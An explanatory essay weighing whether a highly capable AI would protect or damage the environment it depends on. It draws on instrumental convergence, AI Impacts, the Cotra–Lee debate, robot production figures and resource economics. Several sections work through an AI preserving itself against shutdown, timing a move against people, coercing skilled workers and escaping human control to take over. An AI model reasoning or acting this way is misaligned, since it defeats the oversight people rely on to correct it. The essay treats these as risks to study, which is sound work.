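# Would a highly capable AI system have reason to damage the environment it depends on?

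## The two arguments and the questions that decide between them

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which need people to operate the power plants and the grid, replace broken parts, and make new chips as the old ones wear out. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that the chips last about five to seven years. A post on the group's blog concludes that an AI system that killed all humans today would probably destroy itself too, because no one would be left to keep it running.

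Some people are reassured by the dependence argument, which holds that a future AI system that relies on its surroundings will have reason to keep them stable, however capable it becomes. The usual reply is the power argument, which holds that greater intelligence gives a system more power to alter its surroundings and to replace whatever it once needed from them.

In both arguments, "environment" means everything outside the system that affects whether it can run and act, including computers, power, industry, people, climate and living things. "Damage" means a change that leaves part of that environment less able to support whatever relies on it now, whether the system or someone else.

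### Goals, and the means that most goals share

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. A system has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it helps to reach a final goal. Saying that an AI system has a goal means only that it picks the actions it predicts will bring about some outcome, and implies nothing about whether it has feelings. The outcome can be very odd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the examples of counting the grains of sand on one island and calculating the digits of pi for ever in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

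An AI system with an unusual goal can still need the same things as systems with other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show the same few "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on that paper, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so it would rate that as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play, and nothing in its goal would make it care who got hurt as a result.

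Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

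An agent that needs to survive has reason to look after the environment that keeps it running, but if it can always use more matter and energy, it also has reason to take them from wherever they are, including that environment. Instrumental convergence therefore gives an agent a motive both to protect its environment and to damage it, so rejecting the thesis weakens both arguments. AI Impacts makes the similar point that a system without long-term goals has little reason to protect its future or to seize control of resources.

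According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, one of the thesis's critics, finds that it yields only biases, none of them towards survival. Experiments have not settled the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". On its scale, this means that some experiments point that way but have serious limits, often because the settings were artificial. The rating does not estimate how probable the behaviour is.

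### The dependence argument

The idea is older than computers. As *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) recalls, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler thought that machines which could not exist without people might have cause to be kind to them. The scientist James Lovelock later gave a version for the whole living planet. A forum post, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, derives the argument from the convergence thesis itself: if a system has reason to survive, it has reason to protect the people and ecosystems behind its electricity and its components. Step by step, it goes like this:

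1. The system has lasting final goals, which it can still advance in the future.
2. To advance them, it has to keep running.
3. It can keep running only while its environment stays within certain limits, such as a steady supply of power, tolerable temperatures and a source of spare parts.
4. The system knows this and can act on it.
5. So it avoids damaging its environment.

The first premise may not hold for a system that only ever works on the task in front of it. The second holds for many goals, but Bostrom points out that software can copy itself or move to other machines, so the survival of one installation may matter little to a system as long as something with the same goals carries on. Such a system would have less at stake in any one data centre, or in the town around it. The third premise is plainly true of today's systems, but it concerns the system's own limits, which can shift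 as its technology changes. The fourth depends on what the system knows, and even a very capable system can lack the relevant facts.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises imply only that the system has an instrumental reason not to push the parts of the environment it depends on outside the range it needs. A larger gain can outweigh that reason, and the reason does not extend to anything the system can do without.

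The survival premise raises a further difficulty, because the people who supply a system with electricity can also cut it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system intent on preserving itself may find it rational to end its dependence on humans, if it can, and then to prevent them from ever disabling it. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts that a superintelligent system would want supply chains and factories entirely under its own control. The wish to survive therefore gives a system reason to protect a supplier, but also reason to stop needing one. Which reason is stronger depends on how hard the supplier is to replace and how much of a threat it poses. Bostrom warned against relying on instrumental motives for safety because an agent that cooperates to serve its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do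 better by not cooperating.

Dependence might also protect people without any reasoning by the system. Suppose AI systems fail from time to time, and people choose to restore the well-behaved ones. Good behaviour then spreads, much as a useful trait spreads in selective breeding. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that this process can favour behaviour that benefits humans, but only if the systems continue to need human help to recover and people continue to give that help to the well-behaved ones. Growing autonomy undermines the first condition, for instance when the systems put resources into ways of restoring themselves.

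### The power argument

1. Greater capability widens the range of things a system can change. A system that only writes text affects the world through its readers, while one that designs and runs factories affects land, air and water directly.
2. It increases the scale of side effects, since bigger projects disturb more things that were no part of their purpose.
3. It widens the range of substitutes, meaning things that can do the job of a part of the environment once that part is gone. Robots that could repair a power station would be a substitute for its repair crew.
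4. So a more capable system has greater means to harm, use up or replace its environment.

These steps concern means alone. To predict that a system will use them, one has to add a motive, and the usual candidate is the value of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, worked out conditions under which that motive is decisive. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state s, and give an agent a utility function, a score that it tries to make as high as possible. The total is the sum of the scores for the separate regions:

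U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Actions in a region can consume or yield resources, and the agent can use what it gains in one region for projects in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region h, meaning its score for h is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the best score it could reach across all the other regions without additional resources. If collecting resources from h yields at least as much as it consumes, and the agent could use those resources to score more than u elsewhere, then every one of its best plans takes resources from h. Even if the agent cares mildly about h, so that its scores for the best and worst states of h differ by Δ, it will still take the resources whenever they would raise its score elsewhere above u + Δ.

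The agent in this model also trades and cooperates, as long as that brings in more than taking by force. It bears no ill will towards whoever lives in h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the air, water and soil they maintain, would be worth stripping. They note that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, which is only about ten days' worth of sunlight. Over any long period, a system seeking energy would therefore gain far more from the ground and the light that falls on it than from burning what grows there.

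The theorem does not prove that a capable system will damage the environment it depends on. It is about taking resources, which need not cause damage. In the worked example that accompanies the proof, taking and damaging are the same by construction, because the agent can get energy only by permanently scrambling part of a region. A real system can also run on sunlight or wind, which its use does not exhaust. More seriously, the model treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it has no natural way to represent an agent that ruins the environment it depends on, which is the case the dependence argument is about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this. They can add a rule under which certain states leave the agent unable to act, but they call such fixes ad hoc.

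### Power, reason and mistake

An AI system that could damage its environment would not necessarily do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies the same distinction to the risk of losing control over AI: researchers have to find out which abilities could undermine control, and how often and why systems use them.

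A system that is able and willing to cause harm may still not do so. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with bees. People could exterminate bees, which are sometimes a nuisance, but protect them out of self-interest because crops need pollinating. The outcome depends on whether harm serves the system better than the alternatives, and greater capability can make avoidance and cooperation easier as well as destruction. The post also acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, since people have harmed many rainforest species without bearing them any grudge.

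An AI system could also cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish such mistakes from cases in which a system knowingly does what its developers did not want. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and overloads it until it burns out. If that line also supplied the agent's data centre, the agent would have damaged something it needed despite having reason not to. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than harm from misuse or from systems with the wrong aims, because testing and ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes.

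It also matters whether the AI itself needs the part of the environment that gets damaged. Zoltan Istvan, a writer on transhumanism, argued in Merion West that an AI with human-level intelligence would prefer a stable planet, rich in species, to a wasteland. He reports that sceptics reply that a machine has little need of nature. If the sceptics are right, a system could maintain its power, cooling and chip supply while forests and fisheries collapsed, and every premise of the dependence argument would still be true.

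If an AI system depends on people for a service, that dependence gives it reason to protect their welfare only as far as the service requires. The forum post on human extinction presents farming as a model of partnership, because people feed and breed cows, pigs and chickens for protein. A commenter replied by citing battery hens and the male chicks that hatcheries kill at birth because they will never lay eggs.

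A system might instead value living things for their own sake, as conservationists do. That would be a final goal and a separate reason for hope. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives reasons to doubt it. Human concern for nature is uneven, with pandas getting far more of it than the giant earwig, and any similar concern in an AI system would interact with the system's other values.

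### The six questions

Which argument holds depends on the system and on the part of the environment at stake. Six questions decide it, and they are best taken in this order:

1. What does the system depend on, and for how long? Its need for something protects that thing only until a substitute is ready.
2. Does conserving pay? A system can need a resource and still gain more by using it up.
3. Do the system's needs match those of living things? Where they differ, it can look after itself while the biosphere declines.
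4. What does restraint cost? A weak reason to spare something may be enough if sparing it costs almost nothing.
5. Who else draws on the resource? A user who holds back may simply leave more for the others to take.
6. Does the system foresee the harm? A reason to avoid damage has no effect on damage that the system does not see coming.

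## List what the system depends on and when that could end

For each thing the system depends on, the list should include an estimate of when that dependence could end.

For an AI model of today, the list begins with the chips it runs on. They need electricity every second and a cooling system to carry off their heat. Behind the chips is a long supply chain, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces in a post on what AI systems would need to live without people. Specialised mines supply very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, lithography machines etch circuits into the wafers, and builders put up data centres to hold the finished chips. A rough version of the list looks like this:

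| What the system needs | What people do for it | When the system would notice if they stopped | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to months, depending on the power source | Machines that can run and mend a grid |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and water supplies | Minutes after a complete failure | Repair robots on the site |
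| Replacement chips | Make chips, and the machines that make chips | Years, as the old chips fail | Automated factories for both |
| Raw materials | Mine and refine quartz, metals and much else | When stocks run out | Automated mines and refineries |
| Transport | Drive, sail, load and unload | When a delivery fails to arrive | Self-driving vehicles, with robots at each end |

People appear in every row, but the system needs them only because no machine can yet do all of their jobs. It would need electricity even if machines could do those jobs, because any computer uses energy. Computers also give off heat, which is easier to get rid of in a cool climate.

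Some of what people contribute is hard to list. AI Impacts notes that only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step in making advanced chips. Much of the know-how is unwritten, so a system that had read every manual could still lack it. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

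AI Impacts uses these facts to argue against a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and considers four objections to its view that the AI would doom itself.

A very capable system might figure out how to do all the work itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but says the system would have to test its whole supply chain to be sure. Otherwise it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

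The system could practise first, but people could detect this much more easily than a hidden intention, because it is hard to make semiconductors or maintain a power grid in secret. AI Impacts adds that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for example by designing space probes that copy themselves, and calls this an obviously dangerous request.

The system could also coerce or persuade the people who have the skills to help it until it had acquired those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group, because the system would need all the relevant people, across many parts of the world, to cooperate.

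The last objection is that the system might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that the scenario assumes a system with long-term goals, and that the system has to survive to pursue them. It concedes that an AI might kill others and then itself, as some people do, but considers this a separate problem, and a lesser one than an AI that kills to increase its power.

The point about detection is weaker than it looks, because if companies automate their factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, an AI will get its practice in the open and there will be nothing to detect. Cotra expects this to happen. She thinks that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies and chipmakers will race to let them, because it will be faster and cheaper.

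One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it never considers the problem from the point of view of an AI trying to solve it, and so overlooks obvious partial workarounds. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how many. The comment gives no examples, but the system could run on fewer chips, take over chips and fuel that people had been using, or spare the workers it needs most. It also wouldn't need a working chip factory on the first day without people, as long as it had good reason to expect one before its chips ran out.

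### How long the machines would last

A simple calculation gives an idea of that deadline. Suppose chips last six years on average, in the middle of AI Impacts' range, and fail at a constant rate, so that an old chip is no more likely to fail this year than a new one. The share still working after t years is then

S(t) = e^(−t/6)

About 85 per cent would be working after one year, 37 per cent after six, 10 per cent after about 14, and less than 4 per cent after 20.

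The deadline depends on how many chips the system can manage with. If it needs a share m of the original number, it has

T = 6 × ln(1/m) years

A system that can run on a tenth of its chips can last 13.8 years, and one that can run on a hundredth can last 27.6. Each time it halves the number of chips it needs, it gains about 4.2 years. Cotra suggests that AI systems could do this by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. She expects such improvements to run out eventually.

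The constant failure rate is an optimistic assumption, because hardware also wears out. At the other extreme, if every chip lasted exactly six years and the chips in use were evenly spread in age from new to six years old, half would be gone after three years and all of them after six. A system could make its supply last longer by keeping some chips switched off as spares.

Power and cooling would probably fail much sooner. When one chip fails, the others can carry on, but a fault in the power supply or cooling can stop thousands of chips at once. If a site relies on 1,000 parts that each fail once in 20 years on average, and any one failure shuts the site down, the first shutdown would come after an average of 20 ÷ 1,000 years, or about a week. Real sites have backups, so they would last longer, but the backups also eventually need repair. A gas-fired power station stops when its gas supply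 is cut off, while solar panels and batteries can run for years without deliveries if nothing important breaks.

An AI that had lost all human help would therefore have to keep the power and cooling going from the first week and rebuild the chip industry before too few chips were left. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly found that an AI would have to be able to survive without human maintainers before it could cause human extinction.

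Rebuilding the chip industry could be very slow. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines that everyone who works in semiconductors disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the factories. On the constant-rate assumption, a system that took 30 years to do so would have less than 1 per cent of its chips left. If Lee is right, an unprepared system that killed everyone would very likely stop running for lack of chips, even if it had secured its power supply. But in his example the experts disappear suddenly, and an AI that had worked alongside them for years would start from a much better position.

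### When could AI do without people?

Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Besides keeping existing machines running, the systems would have to find new sources of energy and materials as old ones ran short, and cope with changes in their surroundings, including heat and pollution from their own industry.

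This definition depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. A model might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people had kept that job, the robots would not be there when they were needed. Cotra thinks the delay between ability and widespread use within the AI industry is unlikely to be more than a couple of years.

Early in 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance within ten years at a little over one in four.

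They disagree much less about software. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough capable bodies to act through, first because hands are hard to replicate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. This is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars, though she acknowledges that roboticists disagree about this.

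Lee also worries about upkeep. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He points to the small delivery robots that Starship was already running on a university campus six years earlier. They worked well and seemed to need no technical breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back. Even after someone builds a robot with every human ability, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions needed and make them reasonably priced and easy to repair.

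He also expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people. For most tasks, a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 per cent of the work, with a person to load and fix it, is cheaper than a humanoid robot that does everything. An AI system relying on such machines would still depend on people, because the whole process can stop if nobody does the remaining 1 per cent.

Cotra describes two ways AI systems could acquire unwritten knowledge. Companies could train them on the work of skilled chip engineers, which they have good reason to do because chip factories cannot keep up with demand. Or the systems could become such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try to automate chip factory staff, but is not sure that this would make a factory much more productive. Cotra also thinks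 AI could do without humanoid robots if very capable systems directed laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

### What the robot figures show

Factories already use many robots, though mostly for narrow jobs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Its *Press Releases* (2026) page gives a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest density, with 1,066, but even there people in manufacturing outnumber robots by about nine to one. These averages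 do not measure how much of the work robots do, and they exclude mines, power lines and lorries.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. A release from the federation, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025. It adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. The federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of the robots sold that year were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, companies were using others to generate data for training AI, and carmakers were trying out fewer than 100 per plant.

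The number of humanoids has risen quickly since then. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), reports an estimate by the market research firm Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Lee had said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, so the new figures count somewhat in Cotra's favour. But most of the growth came from places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, where robots do little to reduce an AI's dependence on human repair crews. Counterpoint describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

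If robots did become able to do most manual work, companies would still have to build them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. This count is broader than the federation's. Production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against assuming this will continue, because production started from almost nothing and few buyers wanted the robots for useful work.

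Denain and Rivière looked for bottlenecks in the production of humanoid robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Most components are plentiful. The main exceptions are high-precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Their present supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that yearly production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. History gives some support for growth on this scale, but during the Second World War the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

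To set these numbers against the need for people, one has to know how many people today's AI systems depend on. Nobody has measured this. Cotra's guess is tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Suppose the figure is 30 million and one robot can replace one person. At 10 million robots a year, it would take three years to build enough, but only if none of them broke down. When robots do wear out, the fleet stops growing once as many fail each year as factories produce, at a size of

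N = P × L

where P is yearly production and L is the average working life in years. With P at 10 million, the robots would have to last three years to sustain a fleet of 30 million. If they lasted only one year, the fleet would never exceed 10 million, however long production went on. This is why Lee pays as much attention to repair as to production. A robot that can work day and night might replace several people, which would lower the target. For now, no humanoid on sale can replace even one person across the full range of jobs on the list.

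All these projections also assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. Their estimate leaves out robots that build other robots, though they expect such robots to speed up production greatly after the first few waves. Until then, human workers will still have to build the robots that might end an AI system's dependence on people.

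### Dependence as a reason to become independent

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from AI's current dependence on people that AI won't wipe them out. It says that AI needs people to supply its electricity, while people can live perfectly well without AI, and that a rational AI will recognize this imbalance and cooperate. The post says killing everyone would be as silly as humans getting rid of the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy.

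Commenters replied that the post was wrong to treat the present arrangement as necessary. One pointed out that Uber needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. Another noted that the number of horses fell sharply once cars did their work better and more cheaply. One commenter granted that the post had a valid argument against complete or almost complete extinction in the short to medium term. That assessment is fair, but it doesn't establish how long the medium term will last.

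When questioned, the post's author agreed that AI systems would one day no longer need people, but expected them to have other reasons for restraint by then, just as children who become independent do not usually murder their parents. The author thought the most dangerous period would be when human and artificial intelligence were roughly equal, because less intelligent beings make more irrational decisions. The author also expected dependence to protect people during that period. If so, temporary protection would be enough. But, as a commenter pointed out, the claim that greater intelligence brings greater compassion rests on evidence from a single species. After the dependence ends, any restraint has to come from the system's final goals, which the dependence argument does not cover.

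More seriously, the threat of being switched off gives a system a reason to end its dependence itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers a mutually beneficial deal between people and a self-preserving AI that is too weak to overpower them. Such a deal would probably hold only until the AI became able to take over.

The paper argues that AI is better compared to an invasive species than to a predator, the comparison that often accompanies the dependence argument. A predator would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction, but it lives differently from its prey, whereas companies design AI to do the work that people do now. A newcomer that lives in the same way as a native species, and does it better, does not need the native species, which may end up in a smaller role or disappear. The analogy illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is. How well it applies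 depends on how completely AI takes over human work, which Cotra and Lee disagree about.

Suppose a system cares only about its own survival. Let p be its chance of surviving if it turns on people now, and q its chance if it keeps cooperating. It has reason to turn on them only if p is greater than q. The dependence on power stations and chip factories that AI Impacts describes lowers p. But the threat of shutdown lowers q, which may be very low for a system that expects people to replace it with a newer version next month. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that such a system might act against people without being certain that its plan would work.

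Waiting is a third option, and often a better one for the system, because p rises as people automate more of the supply chain. Suppose p is 10 per cent now and will be 20 per cent in a year. If the risk of a shutdown during that year is 30 per cent, waiting gives the system a 14 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.2), which is better than acting now. If the risk is 60 per cent, waiting gives only 8 per cent, and acting now is better. Dependence therefore restrains a system most reliably when it expects people to leave it running, and even then the system may only be waiting, which would look the same as being content to cooperate.

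The reasoning that an AI system will seek independence applies only to systems that plan far ahead and value their survival highly, and the evidence that present models do so is weak. But companies may remove the dependence themselves for commercial reasons, whatever the AI is trying to achieve.

While the dependence lasts, it protects only the people and things on the list. A list of tens of millions of people would cover less than about 1 per cent of the world's population. In practice the system depends on more people than that, because engineers and miners need food, medicine and housing, which other people have to provide.

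### When a few thousand people would be enough

AI systems may go through a long stage in which they still need some people, but far fewer than today, before they become fully self-sufficient. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work under an AI's expert instructions. Lee thought that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse to accept it.

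Lee estimated that tens of millions of people would be needed, far more than a thousand. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the leftover odd jobs, but Lee still thought that thousands of people would be too few because those jobs are spread all over the world. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when a machine jams. Other people have to climb telegraph poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. His argument suggests that geography, rather than the total amount of work, could set the minimum number of people, at least until robots can handle the rare cases or the supply chain becomes much simpler.

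The number of people an AI needs for its upkeep affects what it would have to do to secure that upkeep. AI Impacts could argue that winning the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills is hard while those people number in the millions. Cotra points out that once thousands or hundreds are enough, a small group who had changed sides or been coerced by the AI could keep it running. The system could then survive the loss of almost everyone else, although it would still be far from self-sufficient by her definition.

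An AI might not need to use force to get physical work done. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter that an AI without robots could pay people to do it. He had read about a glove that records touch and hand position. An AI could pay people to wear such gloves while they carried out tasks under its guidance, then train itself on the recordings. If the data were later used to train robots, the workers would be helping to make themselves unnecessary. Clark presents this as a way of thinking about new research, not as a future he endorses.

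It could be hard to tell how far this process has gone. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when robots are everywhere and AI does most of the research, but people still do scattered jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people it could lose without harm to the AI systems, and track how many it still needs from year to year. The trend would be as informative as the current number. If the chain needs 30 million people today and that number halves every two years, it will reach 3,000 in about 27 years, or in about 13 if it halves every year.

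Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still relying on people for essential physical work. People might not stay in charge even if the systems needed millions of them.

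## Work out whether conserving pays more than using up

A company that earns its income from a forest may still make more money by felling all of it, if it can invest the proceeds in something that grows faster than the trees. An AI system in control of a resource would face the same choice, so we can't assume it will conserve the resource just because it relies on it.

### A forest as an investment

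The mathematician Colin Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that the sole owner of a natural resource can sometimes make more money by driving a species to extinction than by conserving it. Economists used to think that a sole owner would look after a fish stock or a forest, because nobody else could take what the owner left to grow.

In the simplest version of his model, a forest contains x tonnes of timber, and the land can support at most K tonnes. Each year the forest grows by

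F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where r is the growth rate of a young forest with plenty of room. Growth slows as the trees crowd one another. The yearly gain is largest when the forest is at half of K, and it stops at K.

Suppose that felling costs nothing and timber always sells for 1 a tonne. The effective discount rate, δ, measures how much less a later gain counts than a present one. At a δ of 5 per cent, 1.05 next year is worth 1 today. The owner of a full-grown forest fells it down to some level x at once and from then on takes only each year's growth. The whole plan is worth

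V(x) = (K − x) + F(x)/δ

The first part is the timber sold now, and the second is the present value of all the later harvests. Leaving one more tonne standing loses 1 now and changes every later harvest by r(1 − 2x/K), which is the return on that tonne. The owner should leave trees standing up to the point where this return has fallen to δ:

r(1 − 2x/K) = δ, so x = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

If δ is as large as r or larger, the owner keeps nothing. With r at 5 per cent, the plans have these values, as multiples of K:

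| Share of K left standing | Value at δ = 1% | Value at δ = 2.5% | Value at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 1.69 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

At 1 per cent interest, the owner does best by keeping the forest at 40 per cent of capacity. At 5 per cent, every tonne left standing loses money, so the owner fells the whole forest. This holds even if the owner has no other income, because they can sell all the timber and live on the interest, which is four times the income from the largest harvest the forest could sustain.

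Even an owner who valued the future as much as the present would keep only half of K, because a full-grown forest adds nothing from year to year. Conserving, in this model, means keeping a productive stock, which can still involve clearing a lot of wilderness. The growth rate matters as much as the discount rate. At a δ of 5 per cent, the owner of a fish stock that grows at 50 per cent a year would keep 45 per cent of K. Slow breeders such as blue whales are the species most at risk.

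### How harvesting costs change the result

The last fish in the sea are much harder to catch than the first. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give the rule for an owner who pays c(x) to harvest each tonne and sells it at price p:

F′(x) − c′(x)·F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ

F′(x) is the return from growth, as before, and c′(x) is the change in the cost of harvesting a tonne as the stock gets bigger. c′(x) is negative because a denser stock is cheaper to harvest, so the second part of the formula adds to the return on leaving fish in the water.

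The effect can be large. Suppose the cost per tonne is inversely proportional to the stock, and equals the price when the stock is at 20 per cent of capacity. With r at 5 per cent, an owner with a δ of 1 per cent keeps 54 per cent of capacity instead of 40. At a δ of 5 per cent, the owner keeps 37 per cent instead of nothing. The owner would not reduce the stock below 20 per cent at any discount rate, because each catch below that level would lose money.

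Greater capability weakens this protection. If better machines cut the cost of harvesting to a tenth, the owner with a δ of 5 per cent keeps only 11 per cent. Machines already bought have a similar effect. Clark and colleagues found that once an owner has bought boats that cannot be resold, only running costs matter, so it is profitable to fish the stock further down until the boats wear out.

How much the cost of harvesting protects a species depends on what one assumes about harvesting. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, took a model in which extinction could be the best policy and replaced its harvesting technology with a more standard one. The owner then had no reason to wipe out even a very slow-growing species. But fish that swim in dense schools stay cheap to catch when few are left, and clearing land can destroy the last orchids without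 anyone having to search for them. According to the economist Anthony Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, most experts think habitat loss threatens more species than harvesting does.

### What discount rate would an AI have?

The value of δ is roughly the owner's impatience plus the risk of losing the resource before using it, or the best return on other investments if that is larger. That return sets a minimum because even a very patient owner will not leave money in trees at 5 per cent when a factory pays 50.

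Researchers have tried to measure the impatience of language models by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological questionnaire and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people. These rates are still steep because the questionnaire measures delays in days, so a gain a year away would count for about 40 to 60 per cent of the same gain now. An owner who discounted timber this steeply would fell any forest now rather than wait for it to grow.

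These figures are not reliable estimates of a future AI's δ, because they come from choices about sums of money and are unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model more impatient and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not respond to delays and rewards in the regular way that discounting predicts. *Utility Engineering* (2025) excluded models with inconsistent answers and found that the larger ones increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. It took this as a sign that they put considerable weight on the future. But an owner who discounts hyperbolically can also plan to start conserving next year and then put it off again when the time comes.

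Developers may be able to choose how patient a system is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to a small model's internal workings, which multiplied the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger signals made its writing worse.

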